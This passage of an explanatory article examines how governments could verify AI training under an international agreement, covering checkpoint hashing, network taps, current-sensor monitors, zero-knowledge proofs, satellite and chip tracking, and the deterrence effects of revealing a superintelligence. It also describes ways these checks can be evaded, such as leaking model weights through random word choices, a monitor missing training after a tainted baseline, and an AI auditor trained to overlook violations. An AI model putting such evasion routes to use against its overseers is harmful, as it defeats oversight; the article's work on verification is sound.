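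The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, so a large violation would normally have many potential witnesses. There may be fewer witnesses as AI takes over more of the research.

### One check from start to finish

Nobody appears to have run a complete check on a working data center, but the proposals are compatible enough to describe how such a check would work. Suppose a developer declares that it will spend three months training a model in a single building.

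1. Before training, the developer gives the verifier hashes of its code, its training data and the model's starting weights. During training it regularly saves the current weights, as a "checkpoint", and hands over the hash of each one.
2. Taps on the network cables hash the data passing through, add the time and send the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the data.
3. The verifier chooses some stretches of training at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
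4. The developer sends the files for those stretches to a facility that both sides trust. Computers there check the files against the hashes, repeat the training from the first checkpoint and see whether they arrive at the second.
5. The facility releases only the result, such as a match or a mismatch.
6. The verifier compares the confirmed work with all the work that the chips could have done in three months.

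Baker and colleagues suggest that two rivals could share such a facility and use it as an information barrier for models. The verifier would supply and secure the computers so that it could trust the results, while the developer would control what leaves the building so that its weights stayed inside.

If 1 percent of the record is false, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding a fault, as with Yampolskiy's image descriptions. If the run has 10,000 stretches, repeating 300 of them takes 3 percent of the original computation. For a run on 100,000 chips, that would occupy 3,000 similar chips for as long as the original training, so the trusted facility would have to be a large data center. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed to repeat each stretch, but every checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes.

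A matching result is strong evidence but not proof, because someone might construct a false record that a second computer can still reproduce. Baker and colleagues would make this harder by requiring starting weights and a training data order that the verifier can confirm are random. Researchers have tested these defenses only in limited experiments. An honest developer's results can also fail to match, because rounding differences between two runs may add up. The verifier must either require the chips to do their sums in a fixed order, which slows them down, or tolerate small differences that a cheat might exploit.

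### Watching the cables

The operator may suspect that the verifier's tap copies secrets, and the verifier may suspect that the operator has tampered with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that doesn't require the two sides to trust the same processor. It would sit where the data center's cables connect to the outside world.

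The design relies on optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fiber into two identical signals. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Another lets the verifier confirm that the operator hasn't altered the hashes. Neither side can use its copy to interfere with the other's.

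The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Network data travels in packets, and each packet carries some values the sender can choose freely, such as certain identification numbers. The gateway overwrites these with random numbers and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule. To produce each random number, each side commits to a number of its own before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

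An operator could still train a secret model inside the building. The gateway is supposed to keep the results from getting out, but it can't yet do this completely. Language models choose their words partly at random, and because of rounding differences, a verifier who repeats the computation can't predict every choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days.

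That is a worst case in which every chip runs at full capacity and the operator controls all the output. The leak would be much smaller if models always gave exactly the same output under the same conditions. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes one of its leading models do this, apparently without slowing it much.

Some very slow leaks will probably remain. The smallest leak that Cankaya and colleagues estimate carries about 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take over 20 million years, but a sentence describing a new training idea could get out in a day.

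### Accounting for the chips

Repeating the declared work shows that it was real. It doesn't show what else the chips were doing, so the verifier also needs an estimate of everything they could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to report each customer's total to the US government twice a year:

compute = peak speed × utilization × active time × number of chips

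Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 100,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the operator's records account for 90 percent of the 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the unexplained tenth is 3.1 × 10²⁵, about three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To rule out a secret run at the EU threshold, the records would have to account for about 97 percent. Over a full year, an unexplained tenth would also exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶.

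Utilization is the hardest of the four numbers to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the chips and the software. If the chips in the example ran at 45 percent and the operator reported 40, it could run 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations without declaring them. But if the verifier assumes 45 percent and an honest company achieved only 40, the company will appear to have ten days of unexplained capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a company use its chips more efficiently.

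Sensors might give a better estimate of what a data center is computing. Power consumption alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Rapid changes in a chip's electric current reveal more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden training, and one caught only 43 percent of training disguised in a way its examples didn't include. Kimpson's program instead learned the current patterns of the declared work (a model answering questions, and an idle chip) and flagged anything else.

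In a day of tests, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is impressive for one chip and a small model of 168 million weights, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier might ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising them at once, as they would in a large training run, but Kimpson couldn't test this with a single chip.

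The method also needs a clean recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added a little training to the recording, the monitor missed hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors could regularly test a monitor with training it should catch, but this would expose only some failures.

Another approach is to make chips unsuitable for large training runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and about four bytes per token, a group that answers users' questions needs to send out only about one megabyte a second. In a large training run, the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to the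 whole model. At one megabyte a second, one full exchange for a model with 405 billion two-byte weights would take more than nine days.

Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code, which makes it attractive to a secretive operator. It would work less well if developers learned to train models with far less communication. Scher and Thiergart list progress in training across scattered sites among the main difficulties for the field.

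### Proving the training run

Rivals may never agree on a facility that both trust with their weights. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for one, because the developer could do all the computing on its own machines. Until recently, using such proofs for training looked hopeless, because Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

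In June 2026, Peigné - Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to bring the extra cost during training down to between 2 and 10 percent. The developer would commit to the whole run but prove only the parts that the verifier selects:

1. The developer commits to the model's design, its training data and its starting weights.
2. The verifier picks some training examples at random. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the committed design, which shows that the commitment describes a program that really runs.
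3. During the rest of the training, the chips hash their intermediate results at every step. Taps hash the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a set of results afterwards.
4. The verifier challenges the developer on a step of its choice. The developer repeats that step and proves that a random selection of the numbers in it are correct.

With 4,605 numbers selected, an error that affects 1 percent of all the numbers would escape detection about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The verifier learns that the step was correct without seeing the weights, the data or the design, but it can work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

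The developer can also commit to a limit on total operations, such as 10²⁶. Every proof then includes a running count, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the count passes the limit. The EU now relies on a company's own word about its training compute, but with this method officials could check a proof instead. The count covers only the declared run, so the verifier would still have to account for the other chips.

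Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working version of the design would take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that determines how training should adjust each weight, was done correctly. They say nobody has demonstrated this for a model with even a million weights, and that they would have to redesign the protocol if it failed. Their plan also leaves out two techniques that leading developers increasingly rely on: using only some of a model's weights for each token, as Llama 4 Maverick does, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

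### Cost and readiness

The taps themselves would be cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price, and taps on the much busier cables inside would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $5 billion site, that means less than $500,000 at the edge and between $10 million and $75 million inside. Similar hardware already records trades at the German stock exchange, although it isn't used there to detect violations by a government.

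| Method | State of development in 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway at the edge | A design and a software simulation, which ran about 2,500 times slower than one typical cable | Under 0.01 percent of the data center |
| Taps inside the data center | A feasibility study, with many of the parts on sale | About 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center |
| Current sensors | At least two experiments, including Kimpson's on one chip | No estimate |
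| Trusted facility for repeating work | A proposal | No estimate |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A design with some measurements of its parts | 2 to 10 percent of the training run, plus the proofs |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | In use in other fields | Relatively low |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the technical methods needed years of research, and most of those in the table are still only proposals. They also wrote that physical access can often replace missing technology. Governments that wanted an agreement next month could send people to count chips, put up cameras and question staff. Until the research is finished, though, the operator would have to let in far more foreigners than it would with a working system of taps and proofs, which would make its secrets harder to protect.

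### Secrecy and sovereignty

The most obvious objection is that monitoring puts a foreign device among a country's most valuable computers, where it might spy or shut them down in a crisis. Baker and colleagues reply that both sides could use the same simple, published design, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample. The operator could keep the devices off the internet and limit how much data they send out. These precautions are slow and difficult, and they work much better for a simple tap than for an AI chip.

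Human auditors are another problem because they can remember what they see. Fixed tests avoid this, but their designers have to foresee every kind of cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore consider AI auditors, which could follow up a suspicious result and then have their memory wiped. Each government would want to be sure that the other hadn't trained the auditor to overlook something, and the auditor might be less capable than the superintelligence it had to judge.

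A government may also fear that a list of its data centers would become a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Data centers are also hard to hide from a rival's satellites, so declaring them may reveal less than it seems to. But the verifier also learns from the accounting roughly when each site was busy and how much work it did. Daley thought a rival might use this sort of information to follow a country's plans. The designers can hide the content of the work, but the verifier needs to know the amount to do the accounting.

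Some proposals go beyond observation and would use chips that block forbidden work, or that stop unless they regularly receive a new license. Whoever issued the licenses would have power over another country's economy and perhaps its defenses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the operator issue its own licenses while the verifier watches. A state that cares about its sovereignty would find the second option easier to accept, but the verifier could then see violations without being able to stop them.

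An international inspection body may seem less threatening than a rival's officials, but it lacks the intelligence services of a great power and takes longer to set up. As a compromise, a national office could hire citizens of neutral countries to conduct the interviews. Potential whistleblowers also need protection from their own government. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator regularly send many relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informer.

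### What a training run says about ability

If all this worked, it would supply evidence that tests alone can't. The verifier could establish that a large training run took place in a particular building and produced weights with a particular hash. Testers could then examine a model with the same hash, perhaps in the trusted facility or in a secure enclave, and know that it wasn't borrowed from another company. If the accounts were complete, the verifier would also know that the declared chips hadn't trained a second model of similar size.

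The size of the run is a much poorer guide to what the model can do. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations might produce a superintelligence, an ordinary model or an expensive failure. As methods improve, developers also need less compute to reach the same ability. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below the EU's threshold. A verifier still using the old threshold would miss that run.

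A strong model can also improve a great deal with very little further training. Muennighoff and colleagues taught a model to reason at greater length in a 26-minute run that took roughly 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold. A run that small would not show up in any accounting of a large data center's computation, so verifiers would have to keep testing a model after its main training run.

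Baker and colleagues see compute monitoring as a way to watch the largest projects, so that governments understand new abilities and can prepare defenses before those abilities spread. They don't expect it to hold back any given ability forever. This approach suits a first superintelligence that comes from one of the largest training runs, but it is poorly suited to one that comes from a clever method on modest hardware.

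Governments could respond by lowering the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors at declared sites could handle a lower threshold, though at greater expense, because they would be monitoring every chip anyway. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first, since smaller data centers are harder to tell apart from other buildings.

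## Could anyone find a project whose owner hides it?

If an owner declares nothing, inspectors have no cables to tap or training records to check. They have to look for things a large project can hardly do without: a building full of hot machines, a lot of electricity, chips that someone made and sold, and people who know what the work is for. Researchers can now read some of these signs well, but they have practiced mostly on sites whose owners weren't hiding them.

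### Buildings, cooling and power

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much computing power is inside:

1. Its researchers find a candidate site, usually through news reports, company announcements or social media.
2. They search satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.
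3. They count the cooling units, measure the fans and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.
4. They convert the result into electrical power and then into H100-equivalents, based on the chips the owner was probably installing at the time.

At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers gives a capacity of almost 212 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so the data center has enough cooling for roughly 160,000 of them.

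Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice Epoch's estimate or as little as half. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. This range overstates the method's accuracy a little, because Epoch had adjusted its formula to fit some of the same data. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another causes bigger errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

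An error of a factor of two hardly matters to a government that only wants to know whether a large AI data center exists. The method is weakest at the first step, finding the site, because Epoch usually starts from a tip. For example, after the *New York Times* alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched one county for freshly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft buildings they came across while looking for one of Meta's.

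On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The figure was about 15 percent when the project began, according to Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Most of what is missing is probably not secret. Epoch says that it misses obscure sites, that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power, and that some buildings show little cooling equipment from above. It also often can't tell which company is renting a data center it has found.

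The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise concludes that satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding an unknown one. They can reveal an owner's exaggeration. In April 2025 the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but a photograph taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where Elon Musk's company xAI had sought permits for 15. In both cases the observers already knew the site's location. Satellites that photograph heat may help find unknown sites, and one launched in March 2026 can distinguish features 3.5 meters across.

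Whether outsiders can find a hidden project depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that. They base this figure on a single small study of sites whose owners weren't trying to hide them. If an owner is hiding a site, they don't think outsiders can rule out even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in under ten months, so a site at the edge of detection could train such a model.

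Investigators could also use electricity records to find the same buildings. An AI data center draws a large, steady load, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, few enough for investigators to check one by one. But the records belong to utilities, which may answer to the government under suspicion. Chips also become more efficient, with computation per watt growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, chips made five years later would need only about 12 megawatts to match the 100,000 H100s that now draw 130 megawatts.

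### Chip sales

Investigators can also trace chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are, and a large company may have chips in dozens of buildings. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could provide further clues.

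Smuggling gives the best evidence of how many chips can disappear from the records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

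Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch then had to guess how much smuggling nobody had noticed. If investigators had caught 80 percent of the smuggled chips, the total would be 375,000, but if they had caught only 10 percent, it would be 3 million. After allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, Epoch arrived at a median of 530,000.

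On the import side, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each probably sold, and got 700,000 chips. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but some of the same cases appear in both.

Official paperwork shows far less. In *Covert Compute*, written for C4ADS, a non-profit in Washington, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, trade data and company records. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months, and that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, Epoch's 660,000 would be worth almost $12 billion, nearly 800 times the value of both finds combined. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly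 and says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

Much of the smuggled hardware is probably scattered rather than concentrated in a covert project. Reporters found dozens of sellers, one of whom described customers ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time. Investigators may still miss larger plans. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* describes a Bloomberg report on plans to install 115,000 Nvidia chips at data centers in Xinjiang, in western China. Bloomberg spoke to more than a dozen people, and those familiar with US smuggling investigations had not known about the construction. They also doubted that any smuggling network could gather 100,000 chips in one place. Nvidia replied that announcing such a data center is much easier than building one, and the plans may never have been carried out.

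### People who know

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying a ban on certain kinds of AI research, eight of which target covert projects. The table lists those eight in Scher's order of priority, with a weakness of each.

| Method | How it would work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure channels, rewards and asylum | Somebody must know about the project and dare to report it |
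| Intelligence on likely suspects | Agencies watch messages, payments and hiring | The agencies must already suspect the right organization |
| Intelligence to find unknown projects | Agencies look for people and groups able to do the work | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Interviews | Officials question researchers about their recent work | A researcher's own government may be listening |
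| International search warrants | Inspectors search buildings, files and computers | Local officials may warn the target |
| Orders from national leaders | Leaders declare secret work a serious offense | The leaders may be running the project |
| Lie detection | Officials screen researchers and other officials | Scientists haven't shown that polygraphs screen people reliably |
| Sting operations | Undercover officers offer illegal work or seek chips to rent | An established project may not need new recruits or suppliers |

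Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find a hidden project. The model for rewarding whistleblowers is a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010. It gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information brings in. A secret government project wouldn't pay a penalty, so another country would have to fund the reward.

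A project is harder to hide when more people know about it. Suppose each has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. If only 50 know, as might happen once AI does most of the research, the chance is about 10 percent. Scher thinks there are probably tens of thousands of people able to advance the most capable AI, few enough for agencies to notice where many of them work.

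The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a rival can discover a project the public doesn't know about. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and stayed out of the newspapers, but Soviet spies inside it sent home details of the bomb's design. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed in 1942 that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. A group of well-known AI researchers who all stopped publishing might attract similar attention, though their silence would reveal less if they worked at companies that already publish little.

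AI may make spying harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, expects AI to help security services watch foreign intelligence officers. It also warns that people who sell made-up intelligence may use AI to produce it. Agencies could then have fewer good informants and more convincing fakes.

### An estimate for a US-China deal

The most specific public estimates of what a search would miss come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In its *Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Each country lets the other's inspectors into its data centers, and both control where new chips go. The scenario is a recommendation, but the group meant its account of the consequences as a forecast.

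The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario. Most AI chips sit in enormous data centers, which are hard to hide. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently enforces the deal. Under these assumptions, it estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so this range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. One branch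 of the scenario gives the covert project about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the world total. The team's median estimate was about 1.5 million before it accounted for the chance that somebody would discover the project.

Tracking today is much less complete. Epoch has matched 78 percent of chips to an owner, and its median estimate is that smuggled chips make up 3 percent of world computing power, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Epoch works from public information and the smugglers faced no inspectors inside China. But it shows how much the 98.5 percent figure depends on both governments opening their records and enforcing the deal well.

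The AI Futures Project expects the hidden 1.5 percent to need more than a decade to produce an AI system that could give its owner a decisive advantage. That forecast depends heavily on how quickly methods improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After about five and a half years at that rate, a project with one four-hundredth of the world's computing power could match what all the world's chips could have done at the start. A covert project would probably improve more slowly, because it would have few chips for experiments and the deal would restrict research elsewhere. But if it could copy other people's discoveries, it might not be much slower.

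One critic asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. The scenario also makes AI research public, which would help a covert project along with everyone else. Its authors reply that the deal would increase the world's AI abilities mainly by adding chips, which a covert project can't copy, and would tightly limit new methods. Another critic thinks the danger is overstated, and would expect espionage to uncover a covert project more than 70 percent of the time in a world that had taken the drastic step of dismantling its advanced chip factories.

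Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledged in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remained very uncertain. In the scenario, governments are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because lie detectors have improved. Nobody knows whether lie detectors that good are possible.

### What a year of silence is worth

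Suppose a government watches a rival through satellites, electricity records, chip sales, informants and intercepted messages, and each of these five sources has a 30 percent chance of exposing a covert project in a given year if one exists. The 30 percent is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these chances. If the sources are independent, the chance that the project escapes all five that year is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 83 percent.

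Hearing nothing for a year should then make the government less suspicious. If it starts out believing there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a project, then in 1,000 such cases 100 rivals have one and 900 don't. Within a year, the sources expose 83 of the 100 projects. Of the 917 rivals about whom the government has heard nothing, 17 have a project, so its estimate should fall to about 2 percent.

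In reality, the sources would probably fail together. A state that is good at catching spies may also be good at controlling its chip records and guarding its buildings. Suppose half of all projects are careless, so each source has a 55 percent chance of exposing them, and half are careful, so each source has only a 5 percent chance. The average is still 30 percent, but silence is worth much less:

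| How the five sources behave | Chance of exposure in the first year | Suspicion after 1 quiet year | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 1.8% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| Half the projects careless, half careful | 60% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All five succeed or fail together | 30% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 1.8% |

In the middle row, the second quiet year lowers suspicion by only one percentage point, because the sources expose nearly all the careless projects in the first year and each remaining careful project has only a 23 percent chance of being exposed in the second. A government that had treated its sources as independent would think it had almost ruled out a project when the chance that one existed was still about 3 percent. The government would gain more from one new kind of evidence that works on careful projects than from many more satellite photographs.

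The calculation also assumes that no source ever raises a false alarm. If each had a 5 percent chance of doing so in a year, about 204 of the 900 innocent rivals would come under suspicion, compared with 83 guilty ones. Fewer than a third of the accusations would be correct. American and British intelligence agencies raised a false alarm before the 2003 invasion of Iraq by concluding that the country had stocks of banned weapons. An alarm therefore needs a follow-up, such as an inspection, before anyone acts on it.

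### Finding the building is not enough

If investigators did find an undeclared data center, they would know only that somebody had a lot of computing power. The machines might be training a superintelligence, forecasting the weather or running a chatbot on chips smuggled past export controls. To find out which, the investigators would have to get inside or persuade somebody who worked there to talk.

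A large AI company could also run a covert project in a publicly known data center by training an undeclared model there. Epoch's satellite method can't show what the chips are computing, so only checks inside declared sites could reveal such a model.

Research leaves even fewer visible signs than training. Barnett examined 36 innovations used to train two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat them in about 28 hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

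These figures make secret research look somewhat easier than it is. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. The computing power used to develop innovations has also been rising, and Barnett calculated that the typical one would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued. Scher adds that some of the most important ideas show their full benefit only in large training runs. A small secret group might therefore discover a valuable method but be unable to use it fully without a large data center. Scher proposes that inspectors review training code at monitored data centers for unfamiliar methods, which could expose such a group when it tried to scale up.

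Someone who steals a trained model doesn't need to train one, so a search for large training sites would miss the theft. Two ordinary eight-chip servers could run one copy of a model with a trillion one-byte weights, using about as much electricity as 20 American homes. The thief could do far more with a million copies, but running that many would require a lot of hardware.

### Unexplained successes

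A superintelligence is useful only if its owner uses it, and the results might be easier to notice than the machine. Scher includes a related method among the 28, in which evaluators test new models for unexplained abilities when a ban should have stopped AI from improving. This requires access to the models, so it can't work when the whole project is secret. Outsiders would have to look for unexplained successes in the world instead.

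Financial success is weak evidence because it can come from luck. If 10,000 investment funds traded on luck alone, about ten would have a one-in-a-thousand year. Ten such years in a row would be much harder to explain by luck, but the fund might have inside information or one very good trading program. Cyberattacks are also ambiguous, because a government that found intruders in its networks might not know who they were, or whether a person or a machine had discovered the flaw they used.

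Scientific results can provide better evidence, because other people can check them. But as public AI improves, fewer results are surprising. If an institute with no known AI program had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2024, intelligence agencies would have had good reason to investigate. An institute that published a comparable proof today might have used a public model.

The most suspicious pattern would be a series of successes by one organization in unrelated fields, all beyond the best public models. Even then, a government should usually investigate before it accuses anyone. Suppose that after a quiet year it still sees a 2 percent chance that its rival has a hidden superintelligence. If it then sees a discovery that is ten times more likely if the rival has one than if it doesn't, its estimate should rise to about 17 percent.

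The owner also decides which successes anyone sees. During the Second World War, Britain read much of the German navy's coded messages and used what it learned against German submarines. The navy noticed that its enemies seemed to know too much and investigated more than once, but each time concluded its codes were secure.

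## Would proof calm rivals or provoke them?

Britain hid its codebreaking because the German navy would have changed its codes on learning of it. But the codebreaking couldn't deter Germany while it stayed secret. The owner of a superintelligence would also have to choose between secrecy and deterrence, because even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would reveal that the system exists. Rivals who saw the proof might negotiate, try to build their own superintelligence, or attack.

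### Knowing that it can be done

Britain was holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, when they heard on August 6, 1945, that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. British intelligence had hidden microphones in the house. The recordings show that Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime uranium research, at first doubted that it was a nuclear bomb. He had thought that such a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Eight days later, he gave the others a lecture that explained the physics fairly well and estimated a far smaller amount.

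Heisenberg had learned almost nothing about the design. But he knew that the bomb worked and that an aircraft had carried it, so the critical mass had to be small, and he could tell which of his assumptions to doubt.

The Soviet case is harder to interpret. Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies, but his government did not create a special committee to run a crash program until August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Its spies had also supplied details of the design, so nobody can tell how much time the demonstration alone saved.

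Proof that a superintelligence exists can persuade a rival to try to build one by raising its estimate of the chance of success. Suppose a project would cost $20 billion and be worth $100 billion if it worked. A rival that sees a 10 percent chance of success expects a return of $10 billion, so it doesn't start. If a competitor's proof raises that estimate to 60 percent, the expected return is $60 billion, and the rival goes ahead even though it has learned nothing about the method.

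AI developers have copied one another in much less than four years. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but it hid the model's full reasoning and published few details. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model. In January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, with its weights and an account of its training. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 79.2 percent for the full version of o1.

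DeepSeek had more to go on than the knowledge that o1 existed. It had published its own work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, OpenAI had named the general approach, and anybody could buy access to o1-preview. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. A developer that proved only that it had a superintelligence would reveal much less.

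Rivals also have less to learn from such a proof than Heisenberg did, because the leading companies are already trying to build superintelligence and expect to succeed. A proof might raise their confidence that it can be built from 80 percent to 100. It would have a larger effect on governments that still think superintelligence is fantasy and, if it revealed which approach had worked, on researchers choosing among several.

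### When states reveal a secret weapon

Some military abilities, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy hears about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines what governments do with such abilities. Its title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks. The machine would work perfectly, but it deters nobody because the Soviet Union hasn't yet told anyone about it.

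In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter, which they did after a spy ring gave the secret away. The United States took years to recover some of the lost ability. If a government instead announces a capability without offering evidence, Green and Long expect rivals to dismiss the claim, as an American general does in the film.

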